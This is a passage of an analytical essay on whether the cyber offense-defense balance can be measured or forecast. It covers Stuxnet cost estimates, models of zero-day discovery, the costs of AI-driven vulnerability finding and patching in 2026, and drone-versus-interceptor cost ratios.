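Slayton and Malone agree on the cost of the defense to within an order of magnitude. Nearly all of their disagreement is about the cost of the attack, and the most important difference is intelligence. Slayton argued that the attackers needed details such as the settings that controlled pressure in the centrifuges, and needed human spies to get them. Malone mentioned extensive reconnaissance in his text but did not list it in his table. He also reported that the attackers had tested the worm on working centrifuges, but he included the cost of only one centrifuge, at $20,000. The rest of his total is $242,000 for computing and a 25 percent surcharge for secrecy. On this point Slayton's estimate is much more believable.

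She called her figures order-of-magnitude estimates and wrote that she had done the analysis largely to show how uncertain any such estimate is. Successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost. Other guesses vary even more widely. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, discussed a report that the worm had cost $1 billion to develop, and a reader's comment there relayed a figure of $20 million from Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security company Kaspersky. Dividing those guesses by Malone's $34.3 million for defense gives ratios of 29 and 0.6, so which side has the advantage depends on which guess is right.

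The defense total is less certain than the agreement suggests. Malone had no record of what Iran spent to protect Natanz, so he made three estimates of Iran's annual nuclear budget: $224 million, based on America's nuclear spending as a share of its economy; $826 million, based on the share of military budgets that nuclear powers spend on their weapons; and $270 million, based on a speech by Iran's president. He averaged them to get $440 million and assumed that 7.8 percent went to security, the same share as at the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

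Only $25.3 million of that $770 million American security budget went to information security. Malone used the whole amount because physical protection mattered at Natanz, where the control systems had no connection to the internet. If he had used only the information-security share, he would have estimated the cost of Iran's defense at $1.1 million, and the ratio would have been 4.2, in favor of defense. He also compared four years of attack with one year of defense. Counting four years of both would have lowered his original ratio from 0.14 to 0.03. His data can support an advantage for either offense or defense, depending on which of Iran's expenses count as defense against this worm.

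The same difficulty affects his estimate for the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, where he compared $72,000 of rented attack capacity with $30.5 million of defense. Most of the defense figure was a guess at the Estonian government's entire cybersecurity budget for the year, which also paid for protection against other attackers. In a third calculation, Malone estimated that a low-budget attacker spends $27,000 and a low-budget American company $36,000, or $1.32 of defense for each dollar of attack. When he added up the spending of all the low-budget attackers and companies in his model, the figure rose to $88 because the model had 67 such companies for every attacker, not because any one company had become easier to attack.

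Valeriano thought Stuxnet was a poor case to study because it was probably an outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. Slayton replied that it deserved study because many states want to use computers to cause physical damage. That reason justifies studying Stuxnet, but not applying its cost ratio to ordinary data theft.

Even exact accounts from both governments would not settle the cost ratio, because they would show only what these attackers spent, and Y is what an attacker would need to spend. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quoted an estimate by Ralph Langner, a control-system security expert who analyzed the worm, that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers wanted the damage to look like the result of unreliable equipment. If the whole operation cost $300 million and the estimate holds for all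 of it, an attacker who didn't care about discovery could have spent less than $150 million, and the ratio would fall from 10 to below 5. Langner also argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) that attacks of this type don't require the resources of a state.

But some of the money spent on hiding the sabotage may have been necessary. Operators who know that someone is sabotaging their centrifuges can shut them down and look for the cause, while hidden sabotage can go on for months. The minimum spending needed therefore depends on the goal. The attackers probably spent more than they needed to break some centrifuges once, but they may have spent too little to stop Iran from enriching uranium for years. Malone wrote that the attackers in his two cases "succeeded on every level," while Slayton called Stuxnet "relatively ineffective."

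## Whether a balance for AI-enabled capabilities can be measured or forecast

Hacking has no obvious equivalent of taking territory, which is partly why Malone and Slayton could disagree about whether Stuxnet had succeeded. AI-assisted hacking has the same problem. An attacker might want to copy a customer database, stop a factory for a week or find one flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and each goal has its own Y. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

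The defender's spending, X, is harder to measure. An army guarding a border is one force with one budget, but a hospital's defenses include its own staff, the companies that write its software and the company that hosts its data, and the software keeps changing. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in repairing a flaw as a single defender. That is reasonable in a model, but in practice it is hard to decide how much of a software company's security spending to count toward one hospital's defense, because that spending protects thousands of customers at once.

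The counterpart of geography is the layout of the network, meaning which machines can reach which others and which have no outside connection. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that defenders choose much of that layout. Unlike a mountain range, it is therefore partly something that X buys.

Some of Glaser and Kaufmann's six specifications carry over to AI-enabled capabilities. An analyst can still state the attacker's goal, name the attacker and the defender, and count losses as well as purchases, although a hacker loses exposed tools instead of soldiers. When intrusions go on for years, it is less clear what corresponds to the outcome of a whole war. The compound balance makes sense for two states that can hack each other, but not for a hospital, which can't make itself safer by attacking a criminal gang. The optimality assumption is the hardest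 to apply, because the best available methods can change with each new AI model and many defenders don't use even the older methods.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on how much the defender has already spent. For example, a larger army can cover a border without gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the ratio also depends on the defender's spending in cyberspace, as in the search for zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not.

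When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. But the software contains a limited number of flaws. Defensive saturation occurs once the defender has found most of them, because the attacker then keeps finding flaws that the defender already knows about, which are useless if the defender has repaired them.

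Let *N* be the number of flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender *D*, neither more than *N*, then

expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The table applies this formula to software with ten flaws.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who spends the same | Effort needed for one expected zero-day | Y/X, measured in effort |
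|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | None |

The ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.4 and then rises again, although neither side has acquired a new kind of weapon. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort, since each hour of searching finds more flaws. In this model, they should help attackers up to a point and defenders after it.

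The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests. Some evidence indicates that AI tools find different flaws. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a security company's comparison of such tools. But tools also disagree when they raise different false alarms, so the 5 percent figure doesn't show how often two tools find the same real flaw.

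The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Lohn expects AI to produce more code for defenders to protect, which would raise *N* while they are still working through the old flaws.

### A ratio that runs the other way

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, compares the effects of each side's next unit of AI. If *q* is the probability of a breach, then

R = (rise in *q* from one more unit of attacking AI) ÷ (fall in *q* from one more unit of defending AI)

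R above 1 favors attack. This is the reverse of Y/X, in which values above 1 favor defense. Before either side has deployed any AI, R is

R<sub>0</sub> = α*N*<sup>ρ</sup> ÷ [δ<sub>0</sub> × *s* × (1 + γ(*N* − 1))]

*N* now stands for places to attack, not flaws.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How much the first unit of AI strengthens an attack |
| *N* | The number of attack surfaces, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops |
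| ρ | How thinly the defender's capacity to process warnings spreads as surfaces multiply, from 0 (no thinning) to 1 (divided equally among them) |
| δ<sub>0</sub> | How effective defensive AI is before attackers adapt to it |
| *s* | How wide a range of warning signals the defender can use |
| γ | How far a warning on one surface helps detection on the others, from 0 to 1 |

Suppose α is 1, δ<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and *s* is 4. With one surface, R<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, which favors defense. With ten surfaces, ρ at 1 and no sharing of warnings, R<sub>0</sub> rises to 5. It returns to 0.5 if every warning helps on every surface. Bono concludes that defenders spend too much on private protection and too little on pooling what they detect, though he did not formally derive this result for many defenders.

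R rises as the defender deploys more AI, because extra defense brings diminishing returns and because the attacker's AI can also weaken defenses once they are in place. In the one-surface case, if attacking AI initially erodes defense at a rate of 25 percent per unit, R rises from 0.5 when the defender has deployed nothing to 1.75 when it has deployed one unit. But if the probability of a breach started at 20 percent, it falls to 8 percent, so the defender is much safer even though R has moved from favoring defense to favoring attack.

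The inverse of R can't be read as a cost ratio because R compares the next unit on each side, while Y/X compares whole forces. Bono also measures intensities of AI use, not dollars.

The two models disagree about the effect of heavy spending. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, a ratio that compares each side's next unit of spending, as Bono's does, equals (*N* − *D*) ÷ *A*. With ten flaws, it falls from 4 when both sides spend 2 to 0.25 when both spend 8. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender can finish by finding all the flaws, while Bono's never finishes because the attacker keeps adapting to whatever the defender deploys. Both models are theoretical, and the choice between them depends largely on whether real defenders can find and repair flaws faster than new ones appear.

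### Which defenders benefit

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed nine arguments that cyberspace favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and found no single answer to how AI would change the balance. He thought it "probably not so useful" to assess which side has the advantage, because either way the goal is to find technology and policies that shift the balance toward defense. For example, he expects more benefit from AI that tests security updates than from AI that writes them, because organizations have often taken much longer to install updates than vendors took to write them.

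This is good advice for choosing among research projects, and it doesn't rely on estimates of attack costs, which Lohn and his coauthors had shown to vary by six orders of magnitude. It is less useful to a government deciding how much to spend, because that decision depends on the size of the problem.

The answer may also differ between defenders. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish leading-edge organizations, such as large technology companies that invest heavily in security, from trailing-edge organizations that run old software with few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. The credit agency Equifax had a security department but missed one system when it installed an urgent update in March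 2017. Attackers got in that May and took the records of about 148 million Americans.

Murphy and Stone argue that many neglected organizations have escaped attack because skilled hackers are scarce and have better targets. Breaking into a small firm is not worthwhile if it costs $10,000 in labor and brings in $4,000. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, even if the firm's defenses are no worse than before. Meanwhile, a large technology company may be using the same AI to repair its software before release.

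They conclude that the offense-defense balance describes trailing-edge organizations poorly, because it presumes that defenders respond to growing risk by investing. An analyst could still calculate a cost ratio using the small firm's actual defenses. But under the optimality assumption, the analyst would have to treat the firm as having excellent defenses that it lacks, and the ratio would be a poor measure of the danger the firm faces.

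### What finding and fixing flaws cost in 2026

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw that the defender finds is no longer a threat. But Project Glasswing shows that defenders can find flaws much faster than they can fix them. The AI company Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By October, the company's models had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, but people had been able to review only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

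VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the total at 37,966 findings in early November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. These numbers leave out a good deal of repair work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out that the public ledger covers open-source software, not the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

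Later that month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects had confirmed patches. The share fixed is 12 percent on this count, compared with 0.6 percent on VulnCheck's. Most of the difference comes from what each source counts as a flaw, not from the additional repairs.

A well-organized defender can do much better. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Mozilla's report that Mythos identified 271 bugs for version 150 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla already had systems for removing duplicate reports, checking patches and releasing updates.

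Pesoli and colleagues separate the costs of suspecting a flaw, confirming it, showing that it matters, preparing a repair, and reviewing and shipping that repair. AI has made the first step very cheap. Smith (2026), in *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan*, reported Contrast Security's estimate that an AI scan of two million lines of code costs about $315, while sorting through the results costs $128,000. Contrast sells security software, so the exact gap deserves some caution. But if the estimate is roughly right, making the scan free would save the defender only about 0.25% of the combined cost.

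Writing a repair can be cheap as well. In *PatchBench* (2026), 11 AI agents attempted 213 repairs each for about $6,500, or $2.80 per attempt. Counting a patch as correct whenever it stopped the original demonstration of the flaw overstated the number of correct repairs by a factor of 1.83, so about 55 of every 100 such patches were correct. Increasing the budget soon stopped improving the results. The $2.80 excludes the cost of having people review a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

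Attackers also have to separate real flaws from false alarms. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) found that verifying a suspected flaw cost its AI agents 11.1 times as much as suspecting it. Attackers must then turn a confirmed flaw into a working attack. Pesoli and colleagues note that one buyer was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, a price for reliable, exclusive access. But an attacker may need only one usable flaw, while the defender has to sort through the whole list of suspected ones.

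### Why prices do not give a ratio

None of these cost figures comes from a test that gave an active defender a fixed budget and raised the attacker's budget until the attacker succeeded. A test without an opponent can measure the cost of a step in attack or defense, but it can't measure Y/X.

*VulnGym* (2026) comes closer. It simulates a network in which the defender repairs flaws with a set amount of effort, in person-days for example. It is designed to compare policies for choosing which flaws to repair, so it doesn't give the smallest attacking budget that would succeed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) includes costs for both sides. The defender commits its spending first, and the attacker sees this and chooses how hard to search. But the model predicts what an attacker would choose to spend, which may be nothing if the target isn't worth much, whereas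 Y is what the attacker would need to spend to succeed.

AI could make a proper test easier. Testers could run Lynn-Jones's war game on a computer network with AI agents as the commanders, starting each round with identical copies of the agents to keep their skill constant. The result would apply only to that network and those agents, and it would leave out the slow human work of approving and installing repairs.

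Comparisons of drone prices make the same mistake as treating a scan as the price of an attack. Common estimates put an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone at about $35,000 and an American Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.009, apparently an overwhelming advantage for offense. But if interceptors are the whole defense,

Y/X = (drones needed ÷ interceptors deployed) × (price of a drone ÷ price of an interceptor)

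The price comparison gives only the second fraction, and only for one choice of interceptor. Suppose an attacker needs ten hits to disable a power station, and the defender has 100 interceptors, each of which stops a drone 90 percent of the time. The attacker then needs 100 drones, which cost $3.5 million. If the interceptors are Patriots, they cost $400 million and the ratio is 0.009. If the defender can stop as many drones with 100 interceptor drones at $5,000 each and $3 million of radar and crews, its defense costs $3.5 million and the ratio is 1. The optimality assumption requires the analyst to use the cheaper defense.

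The ratio also depends on the attacker's goal. If disabling the station takes 50 hits, the attacker needs 140 drones, because 40 will meet no interceptor and ten of the other 100 will get through. The ratio then rises to 1.4, even though prices haven't changed.

Increasing both forces equally also changes how many attackers get through. If both sides double their forces in the first case, 200 drones meet 200 interceptors and 20 drones get through instead of 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to keep favoring attackers in missile defense, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could block every path to the target. They think defensive drones might eventually fill the airspace, though, since drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn.

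### Can anyone forecast the balance?

Even a good measurement of the cyber balance might not stay accurate for long. Anthropic reports that language models went from finding under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. A cost estimate from the start of that period would have been out of date by the end. Governments and companies also keep some capabilities secret, so the cheapest publicly known attack may not be the cheapest available.

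Defenders also adapt. According to The Information's *'Nobody's Ready'*, the chief executive of the software startup Atomicwork told a team of about 30 engineers to drop everything and work on security after a series of incidents. Other responses are harder to foresee. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* describes defending software by adding harmless code that looks faulty, so that attacking agents waste their budgets checking it. A forecast of attack costs that ignored such defenses would be too low.

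A forecaster may still be able to predict which way the balance will shift. Such predictions resemble the relative estimates that Glaser and Kaufmann defended. If organizations install updates faster and nothing else changes, attacking them should become harder, whatever the ratio is today. These predictions work best when a change affects only one side's costs.

Forecasting works less well for tools that both sides will get. With ten flaws in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, raising both sides' effort from 5 to 8 reduces the expected number of zero-days from 2.5 to 1.6. With 100 flaws, the same increase raises it from 4.8 to 7.4. Someone who doesn't know how many flaws remain therefore can't tell even which side better search tools will help next year.

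A recent discovery in cryptography tests both positions. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing AI models it had not released, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, they had always existed. An analyst who relied on public knowledge a year earlier could have greatly overestimated the cost of attacking the affected systems, and no audit of the defenders' spending would have revealed the error. Outsiders still can't correct the estimate, because the companies are withholding their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

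The defenders changed their plans too. Both companies moved up their switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which don't share the weaknesses, from several years away to the first half of 2027. A forecast based on their earlier timetable would have been wrong about defense as well as attack.

The case for predicting direction is somewhat stronger. Anyone who learns of the weaknesses should find the affected systems cheaper to attack, and switching to the new standards should remove that advantage. But these predictions became easy only after the discovery, and they point in opposite directions. The net effect depends on whether attackers find the weaknesses before slower organizations switch. Two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, so another discovery is plausible, and many organizations will probably switch late, judging by Murphy and Stone's figures on software updates.
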